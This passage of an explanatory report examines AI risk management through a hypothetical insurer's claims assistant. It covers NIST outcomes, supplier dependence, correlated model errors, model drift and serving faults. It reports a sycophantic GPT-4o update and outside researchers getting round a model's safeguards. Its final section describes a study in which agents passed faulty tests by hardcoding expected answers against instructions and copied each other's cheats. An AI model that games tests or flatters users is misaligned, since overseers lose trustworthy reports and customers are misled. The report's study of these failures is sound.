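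Manage 2.4 requires a mechanism for bypassing or deactivating a system, and people who know they are responsible for using it. NIST lists several occasions for using it, such as when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or when the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce them. The insurer would have to decide who can switch the assistant off on a Sunday, and who will then answer the customers. At six minutes a question, answering 100,000 questions a month would take staff 10,000 hours, the work of more than 60 full-time employees. If the insurer has let those employees go, it may be unable to switch the assistant off. It could more easily disengage part of the system by having staff review only the 5,000 answers that deny cover, which would take 500 hours a month, or about three employees.

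### Tasks without methods

The Playbook is most specific where statisticians and engineers had already developed methods. For Measure 2.5, on whether a system is valid and reliable, NIST names confidence intervals, bootstrapping (re-estimating a result on many random resamples of the data) and cross-validation (testing a model repeatedly on data held back from training). It also explains construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a team that scores job applicants for "hireability" has to show that its score reflects that quality.

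Elsewhere an outcome can do little more than restate the problem. Under Measure 3.2, organisations should consider ways to track risks that have no metrics. The Playbook text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2* adds that these may include new ways of measuring, which in effect means the organisation doing its own research. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that residual risk does not exceed its tolerance, but neither this outcome nor Map 1.5 explains how to choose the tolerance. None of the 72 outcomes mentions a human baseline by name. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, the Playbook does suggest comparing an AI system's risks with human performance, but that suggestion does not settle how to make the comparison fair.

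The outcomes on third parties have a different weakness. Manage 3.2 covers monitoring the pre-trained models that organisations use in development. The vendor could do some of this by asking the model the same questions every week, but it could not tell from the answers alone what the developer had changed, or whether the change had affected answers to other questions.

### Objections to the drafts

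The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, welcomed NIST's voluntary and flexible approach but wanted more detailed methods. NIST's second draft based estimates of likelihood on expected use, past uses of similar systems and incident reports. The federation objected that track records would understate the risks of advanced models, because these models behave in ways that have no precedent. It proposed that organisations without relevant data should cap the possible harm, for example by limiting the scale of a system's use until they can guarantee that the risk is low enough.

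At the insurer, this might mean limiting the assistant to 1,000 questions a month at first. Even at six wrongful denials per 1,000 answers, it would then make six a month instead of 600. The proposal is useful because it works without an accurate estimate of likelihood. NIST did not add it to the final wording of Map 5.1, the outcome on likelihood.

The federation also asked for guidance on deciding whether to deploy a system when catastrophic risks may be present. It criticised some of the Playbook's suggested actions as too vague, including one to "collaboratively establish policies that address third-party AI systems and data". It recommended case studies and updates at least once a year. NIST committed to a formal review of the framework by 2028. It added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and is now revising the framework itself.

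The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, objected more fundamentally that it was unrealistic to rely on voluntary adherence when companies had to decide whether to give up profits from a tool they had already invested in. Without a regulator or a binding agreement, it argued, companies would still have an incentive to favour profit while other people bore the harm. It also wanted affected communities to share in decisions. Under the final text of NIST's Measure 1.3, organisations only consult those communities, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can consult them less.

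Several of the ACLU's criticisms concerned individual outcomes:

- Measure 1.1 did not specify how users and affected communities would help decide which risks to leave unmeasured. A company could document that it had chosen not to look for wrongful denials and still satisfy the wording.
- Measure 2.3 covered a system's performance in conditions like those of its use, but not whether those conditions still held. The ACLU pointed to the pandemic, which invalidated many predictive models. The finished Playbook partly meets this objection, as it suggests alerts for when incoming data differ from the data in earlier tests.
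- On Govern 6.2, the draft Playbook implied that the main protection against a supplier's failure was redundancy. The ACLU replied that some services have no substitute, so organisations should also plan to retire the system.

The ACLU wanted organisations to treat retiring an AI system as a normal outcome. It proposed that they publish in advance the conditions under which they would withdraw one, and that NIST include case studies of abandoned projects. The insurer could announce that its assistant would stop answering questions about cover if handlers confirmed three wrongful denials in a month. A public commitment would be harder to ignore than a tolerance recorded in an internal file. But it would also give managers a reason to avoid looking for a third denial, unless somebody independent did the checking.

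NIST says it offered a catalogue of outcomes instead of uniform requirements so that organisations of any size could use the text, in any sector and under any country's laws. Although the guidance is voluntary, Stanford HAI, a university research institute, noted that it could have enormous influence in setting de facto standards and best practices.

The ACLU was probably right about incentives, and NIST came close to agreeing when it remarked that the framework would not supply them. But Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, so NIST was not free to write a binding one. The federation's criticism is harder to answer, because a voluntary framework can still contain a worked method for estimating the likelihood of a new kind of failure, and the flexibility that NIST valued does not help an organisation that does not know where to start.

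Elham Tabassi, who coordinated NIST's work on AI, said in *AI Risk Management*, an interview with Wiley, that NIST had tried to align the framework with the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Two international standards from 2023 cover similar topics. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, like NIST's text, and adapts ISO's general approach to risk management for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for an AI management system, including risk assessments, assessments of the system's impact on people, and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, so the insurer could make certification a condition of its contract with the vendor. NIST's framework does not give customers this option. However, the certificate would cover how the vendor manages AI, not how often the assistant wrongly denies cover, and the vendor would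 still set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

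## Since 2022: systems built on another company's model

The bank regulators' 2011 advice on vendors assumed a product with one purpose, such as a credit score. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began building products on general-purpose models, which a developer trains on broad data and other firms adapt to many tasks. This increased third-party risk, the risk from models, data, software or services that another organisation supplies.

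NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile explains why generative AI makes this risk worse. The training data may be too large for people to vet. Because models are so difficult to train, many firms reuse the same few. And when a system with many outside components goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which component caused the problem.

### The insurer's supply chain

Five kinds of organisation contribute to each answer from the insurer's claims assistant. The table shows what each typically knows, controls and can promise.

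| Party | Knows | Controls | Can promise by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Where their own text came from | Whether to license it | That they had the right to license it |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model, its safeguards and who may use it | Security and confidentiality, but rarely accuracy on a customer's task |
| Cloud company | Outages, and where the computing takes place | The machines that run the model | A level of availability |
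| Vendor | Its own instructions and tests, and which model it rents | The instructions, the document search and the rule for passing questions to staff | Use of the right documents, response times and help with testing |
| Insurer | Its policies, customers and past claims | What customers may use the assistant for | Payment of valid claims |

Suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The vendor's software searches the policy documents for the relevant clause and sends it, with her question and the vendor's instructions, to the model on the cloud company's machines. The assistant wrongly tells her that she is not covered. The search may have found last year's policy, the instructions may have asked for answers too short to mention exceptions, or the model may have misread the clause. The vendor can repeat the question with the correct clause and allow a longer answer.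 If the answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in the model. The vendor cannot repair the model, so it can only reword its instructions or rent a different model.

Contracts don't solve this problem, because each firm makes promises only about what it controls and usually limits what it will pay. Suppose the vendor caps its liability at one year's fees, or $300,000. Ten wrongly denied claims of $20,000 each month come to $2.4 million a year. If every customer discovered the mistake and the insurer paid them all, it could recover at most an eighth of that total from the vendor.

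### Why the developer's figures may not fit

A developer can measure its model's error rate correctly and still give an insurer that uses the model a misleading figure. Suppose the model gets 0.5% of simple insurance questions wrong and 20% of questions about exceptions to a policy. Questions about exceptions make up 2% of the developer's test but 30% of the questions at the insurer, because customers with simple questions find the answers on its website. The model's error rate would then be about 0.9% in the test and 6.4% at the insurer.

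developer's error rate = 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.9%

insurer's error rate = 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.4%

The model is the same in both cases, but the insurer's customers get about seven times as many wrong answers per hundred questions. Neither the developer nor the vendor could have calculated the insurer's error rate without knowing what its customers ask.

The two companies may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one called Fable 5 in June 2026, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that screen requests for dangerous uses. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set these classifiers to block some cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. That is a reasonable choice for a developer worried about hackers, but a customer claiming on a cyber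 insurance policy might well ask how an intruder got into her computer. If a classifier blocks her question, the insurer has failed to help a customer, even though the classifier is working as the developer intended.

Many buyers try to close such gaps by sending the vendor a questionnaire, which can establish which model the vendor uses, where the data goes and whether anybody has tested the assistant for bias. However, the vendor cannot pass on what the model's developer has not disclosed to it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the European Union's AI Act into practical questions for a recruitment system built on another company's model. They concluded that such firms struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance, although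 the law holds them responsible for the finished system. A firm can use these questions to find the gaps, but it cannot use them to force the model's developer to answer.

The insurer most needs to know how often the assistant wrongly denies cover, and nobody can know that until somebody tests the assistant on the insurer's own questions. To be reasonably confident that wrongful denials occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000, the insurer would have to test it on about 30,000 past questions and find none. Checking every answer at six minutes each would take 3,000 hours. If 5% of the answers deny cover, staff need to check only those 1,500, which would take 150 hours. A small insurer could do that before launch, and would learn more from it than from a long questionnaire.

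### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the vendor could learn from what developers publish about their foundation (general-purpose) models. This third edition of an annual survey gave 13 companies a score out of 100, based on indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. One indicator is whether a company discloses the main sources of public data used in training. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that did not, and let the companies respond.

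Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average transparency score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The trend is less clear than these figures suggest. Some of the fall occurred because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. Much of the previous year's rise came from a new procedure that let companies disclose information directly to the researchers. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs revealed how much computing it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest.

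Companies disclosed least about training data, computing resources, and how people use their models and with what effects. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score partly reflects memorised answers. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and components.

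Developers that sell mainly to businesses did much better, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaging 78. This suggests that companies can disclose a lot despite trade secrecy when their customers want them to. The insurer could ask its vendor to consider one of these developers. It would still need to test the assistant, because the index measures disclosure, and a developer that discloses a lot may still have a worse model.

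### Twenty insurers and one model

Reuse of a few models also creates a risk that no single deployer can see. NIST's profile warns that foundation models can become single points of failure for the systems built on them. Suppose 20 insurers each face a 1% chance per year that their assistant fails seriously, perhaps by misreading a common clause in thousands of answers. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten insurers out of 20. If the failures are independent:

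chance that exactly ten fail = 184,756 × 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵

Adding the chances of 11 or more failures barely changes the result, which is about one in 600 trillion. If all 20 insurers use one model, and any failure affects them all at once, the chance that ten or more fail together is 1%.

Each insurer's own risk is 1% in both cases, so its risk assessment would look the same. The average number of failures is also the same, at one every five years. With independent assistants, at least one insurer would have a failure in about 18% of years, and the others could learn from it. With a shared model, there would be no failures in 99 years out of 100, and all 20 insurers would have one in the remaining year. Even if the shared model accounts for only a fifth of each insurer's risk, the chance of ten or more having failures in the same year is about 0.2%, over a trillion times the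 chance with independent assistants.

Real insurers would not all choose the same model, but the benefit of choosing different ones depends on how differently the models fail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

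Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An insurer that used one of the best models on the market as a backup for another might therefore get less protection than it expected.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, the researchers will count a shared error, which could also help explain why accurate models agree more. NIST notes that common test sets contain such mistakes. The third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well job applicants suited vacancies, does not settle this, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings. Any quirk in those ratings would look like an error common to all the models.

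Forecasting avoids this difficulty because real events provide the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors move together perfectly. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Some correlation is inevitable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, who face the same surprises, but those figures come from earlier work and may involve easier or harder questions.

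Legal questions are closer to an insurer's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right only 80% of the time, would have reached more than 99% by majority vote. Weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes, which explains part of the shortfall. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the majority was wrong even though at least one model was right.

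These studies used test questions, and nobody can read an insurer's rate of shared errors from them. A simple formula shows why it matters. Suppose a second model repeats every decision on cover, and staff review any disagreement. If *p* is each model's rate of wrongful denials and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both wrongly deny cover = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If *p* is one in 10,000 and *r* is zero, both models would make the same mistake about once in 80 years. If *r* is 0.5, staff would catch about five of the ten wrongful denials each month. The check is still worthwhile, but a manager who assumed the models' errors were independent would think the problem was solved.

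Vendors also use one model to grade another's answers, which is much cheaper than paying experts. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. They recommend calibrating each judge against known correct answers. The insurer's claims handlers must therefore still check some answers themselves.

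People outside the companies can also be harmed. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this difference may reflect applicants who were unsuited to the job rather than errors by the models. But if different firms' models make similar mistakes, a person whom one model misjudges is more likely to be rejected elsewhere too. The same could happen to a customer looking for insurance.

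### The withdrawal of June 2026

A supplier's model can also become unavailable even when it works well. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

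The order relied on export controls, rules that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, described this as the first time the government had enforced them to control access to an AI model. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that the government's own testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

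The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who rented it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

No test of the model's answers could have predicted this, because Fable 5 would have passed the same quality tests on the morning of 12 June as on the day before. A better contract would not have kept it running either, because a developer cannot promise to disobey a government order. At the insurer, 19 days without the assistant would leave staff to answer about 63,000 questions, or 6,300 hours of work.

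Few companies had probably come to depend on a model that was three days old, and those that had could return to an older one. A similar order against a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would do far more damage. *Total Recall*, the consultancy Forrester's advice to businesses, points out that the law may even bar a vendor from warning its customers. An industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

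The chance of another withdrawal is difficult to estimate. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, argued that the June order had turned the administration's voluntary framework for advanced models into a de facto licensing system. The government had not published that framework by October, and it was unclear which models it covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A deployer therefore cannot look up whether the model behind its product is at risk, but it can still prepare for losing the model for any reason.

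### Inventories and contracts

NIST's Generative AI Profile attaches specific actions to the main framework's outcomes on third parties. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, organisations should keep an inventory of outside parties with access to their content, update their checks on vendors, and record incidents involving suppliers' systems. They should also document supply chain risks to identify where they rely too heavily on others. Further actions in myctrl.tools' *Manage 3* include testing for malware and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data.

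NIST recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, or after connecting the model to a collection of documents. This directly addresses the mismatch between the developer's tests and the deployer's use. The vendor connected its rented model to the insurer's policies, so it should test the combination instead of relying on the developer's results. NIST also recommends reviewing training data for dangerous information and intellectual property violations. This is less realistic for a deployer, because neither the vendor nor the insurer has the data.

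An inventory takes little effort and can reveal shared dependencies. Forrester advises businesses to find out which model each tool uses and whether the vendor has tested an alternative. The insurer might discover that its claims assistant, fraud screening and call-summary software come from three vendors but use the same model, so all three would stop working if that model were withdrawn. It might also find that its chosen backup for the claims assistant depends on that model.

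However, an inventory shows only one company's dependence, so the insurer could not tell from it that 19 competitors had made the same choice. A regulator or trade association would have to collect and compare inventories from the whole industry, and vendors would have to name their suppliers accurately.

Once the insurer has its inventory, it can ask the vendor for terms such as these:

- The vendor names the model, its developer and the cloud company, and gives notice before replacing any of them.
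- Before launch, the vendor runs the insurer's own test questions and hands over all the answers.
- The vendor keeps a second model ready and tests it on the same questions.
- If a supplier suspends the service, the vendor tells the insurer within an hour, unless the law forbids it.
- When the contract ends, the insurer can take away its documents, test questions and records of past answers in a usable form.

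The vendor controls what these terms cover, so even a small insurer might get them. The insurer is much less likely to change the developer's terms, because a developer with millions of customers has little reason to negotiate with a vendor that spends a few thousand dollars a month, let alone with the vendor's customer.

Small insurers could bargain together. A group of 20 would be worth more to a vendor than a single insurer, but they might all end up on one model and recreate the risk of shared failure. Sharing the cost of testing would be safer. They could pool past questions and expert answers, use them to compare several vendors' products, and then buy separately.

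### Outside assessors

Deployers who cannot inspect a model might rely on someone who can. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automating AI research. METR reviewed a version that differed from the public one, and its updated review anticipated changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

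A developer could let assessors work inside the company, which would be a real improvement on a questionnaire because they could look for problems the developer has not thought to disclose. But if their access depended on an agreement with the company, they would be in a weaker position than a bank examiner, whose access comes from the law.

Either arrangement would help small deployers only indirectly. METR's review is free to read, but it deals with catastrophic risk, and someone assessing that risk is unlikely to examine how the model interprets an insurance exclusion for gradual water damage.

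### Fallbacks and open-weight models

A fallback protects the insurer only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the main model. A second model from the same developer would have been enough in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed online. It would not help if the developer went bankrupt or had a serious security breach. A model from another developer would help in those cases, but not necessarily if the government issued an order against all the most capable models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt every new release.

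An open-weight model offers stronger protection. Its developer publishes the weights (the model's parameters), so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they have published the weights. The developer therefore cannot switch off a deployer's copy or change it without the deployer's knowledge. The government could still forbid companies to use the model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

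Mozilla puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap that is unlikely to matter for most questions about a household policy. But open-weight models don't make the supply chain transparent. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included a full account of the training data. Open-weight developers scored higher than others on average in the Transparency Index, yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all came in the bottom half. Open-weight models also don't prevent shared errors. If 20 insurers download the same model, it can misread the same clause for all their customers, even though nobody can withdraw it from all the insurers at once.

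Running a model also takes skills that a small insurer may not have. Somebody must secure the computers, install fixes and keep enough capacity for the day after a storm. The insurer could pay its vendor to do this. It would then depend on the vendor again, but not on the model's developer.

For many small deployers, the most practical arrangement may be to rent a closed model for everyday use and have the vendor keep an open-weight model in reserve. The vendor would test both each month with the same questions, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If the main model became unavailable for 19 days, the reserve model could answer the 63,000 questions while staff reviewed every denial of cover. At the usual rate of denials, staff would review about 3,200 answers, which would take 320 hours, compared with 6,300 hours if they had to answer every question themselves.

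## Since 2023: models that change after the deployer has approved them

Even if the insurer has tested the assistant on its own questions, the results apply only to the version it tested. A hospital's alert can go wrong because the patients change. With a general-purpose model, the developer may also change the model or the software around it.

### What can change

| Change | What happens | Can the insurer see it? |
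|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer replaces the model behind a name that stays the same | Only if the developer announces it and the vendor passes the news on |
| New instructions or filters | The vendor rewords its instructions, or the developer adjusts a safety classifier | The vendor's changes, if the contract requires notice. The developer's, mostly through unexpected refusals |
| Routing | Software chooses which model or server answers each question | Rarely |
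| Serving faults | The machines that run the model produce bad output from unchanged weights | Only through complaints and odd answers |
| Retired versions | The developer shuts a version down and the vendor has to switch | Yes, if the vendor forwards the notice |
| Later fine-tuning | The vendor trains the model further, for example on claims letters | Yes, if the vendor reports it |
| Stored memory | The assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations and uses them later | Only if the vendor logs what the assistant stored and retrieved |
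| New tools | The assistant gains a new power, such as changing a claim record | Usually, because the insurer has to grant access |
| Contact with other agents | The assistant reads work or messages from other AI agents | Only if the logs show what each agent read |

Most of these changes don't alter the model's weights, so its version number stays the same. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at workshops NIST held in 2025 described difficulty "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and checking new features before their organisations began using them.

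Some vendors accept model changes in advance without much thought. OpenAI offers software developers a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI switched it to a newer model. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use, but a vendor that ignored this advice could have had a different model answering the insurer's customers the next morning.

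### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. They gave both versions of each model the same eight sets of questions. These are the results for GPT-4 on seven of them:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, answered correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% |
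| "Happy numbers" in a range, counted correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey questions, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems, code accepted as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches, answered correctly | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions, answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

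On the eighth set, visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's performance often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The researchers had asked the models to reason step by step about the numbers. In March GPT-4 did so, and its responses averaged 638 characters. In June it did not, and its responses averaged four characters, little more than the length of "No".

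Many readers took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those abilities the model displays.

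The critics also found that the prime number test was flawed because all 500 numbers in its first version were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". With only primes in the test, this change in guessing looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. Their composites were different from the critics', so the drop from 84.0% to 51.1% does not necessarily contradict the critics. The critics had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have a factor below 30. A model that looked for small factors and guessed "prime" when it found none would do well on Chen and colleagues'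 set and badly on the critics'. The March version may have worked roughly like this, while the June version called nearly every number composite.

The critics were also right about the code. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. The newer model was therefore better at programming but worse at following the requested format.

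The distinction matters for repairs, because a vendor can often correct a habit by rewording its instructions but cannot restore a lost ability that way. It matters less to customers until the repair is made. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had started to capitalise the word. If the vendor's software searched for "[no]" to decide which answers staff should review, it could miss "[No]", and staff would stop seeing denials of cover.

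Chance does not explain changes this large. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey between March and June, but when the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June one. The changes may still be larger than usual, since the researchers wanted to show that drift can occur and did not attempt a full assessment. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly on 21 sets of questions and, according to Chen and colleagues, mostly found shifts of less than 5%.

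### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the responses that score well. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

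The update did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard because people tend to enjoy flattery, so their reactions can make the fault look like an improvement.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It had expected the update's effect to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

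A similar change to the insurer's assistant could pass an accuracy test. The assistant might quote the flood exclusion correctly and then agree with an upset customer that she deserves to be paid. She would have reason to feel misled when the insurer rejected her claim.

A change can also spread from a feature the insurer doesn't use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of goblins became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, mainly because of a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of goblin mentions. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without it. OpenAI removed the signal but had already started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit.

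Mentions of goblins in an insurance answer are harmless, but a habit of reassuring people could spread in the same way. An insurer that read "improved an optional personality" in the release notes would see no reason to test its assistant again.

### Faults in serving the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 that made Claude's answers worse without any change to its weights. On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server, so the problem affected a few users repeatedly and most users didn't notice it.

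The second fault, from 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved how the model chooses each word, which it does by calculating a probability for every candidate. While trying to fix an older problem, Anthropic introduced code that exposed a bug in the software that finds the most probable candidates. That software could then return completely wrong results, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

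Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log of public notices, that it had found the causes and acted on each.

The insurer would have had little chance of noticing sooner. If 0.8% of the assistant's answers came from the wrong servers, a monthly sample of 500 would contain about four of them. Even if two of those were wrong as a result, they would not stand out, because a typical monthly sample has 25 wrong answers and 30 would be unremarkable.

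The 2026 case concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it tried to save computing by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the assistant forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
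- On 16 April it told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Companies that rented the models directly were unaffected, because all three changes were in the products Anthropic had built around the models. The insurer's vendor also controls a product built around a model, and could easily add a similar word limit to make the assistant less tedious. The assistant might then leave out the exceptions that decide whether a customer is covered.

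Even when a developer reports a fault quickly, a deployer may learn little from the notice. On 27 October 2026, eight minutes after the first posting, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) stated that the company was investigating "a potential issue". That wording is reasonable so early on, but the insurer could not use it to decide whether to switch the assistant off.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

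AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so an agent's behaviour can change because of what its teammates have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing a program that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

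In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, where software marked each program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The agents' instructions also caused cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without it. A vendor could write such a sentence without realizing that it would lead agents to cheat.

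An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated, possibly because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to do it. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that the system had accepted it.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating did not always continue on the next problem. Agents that went straight on to a second problem, whose record was still empty, cheated 70% of the time if the first problem's record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if that record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

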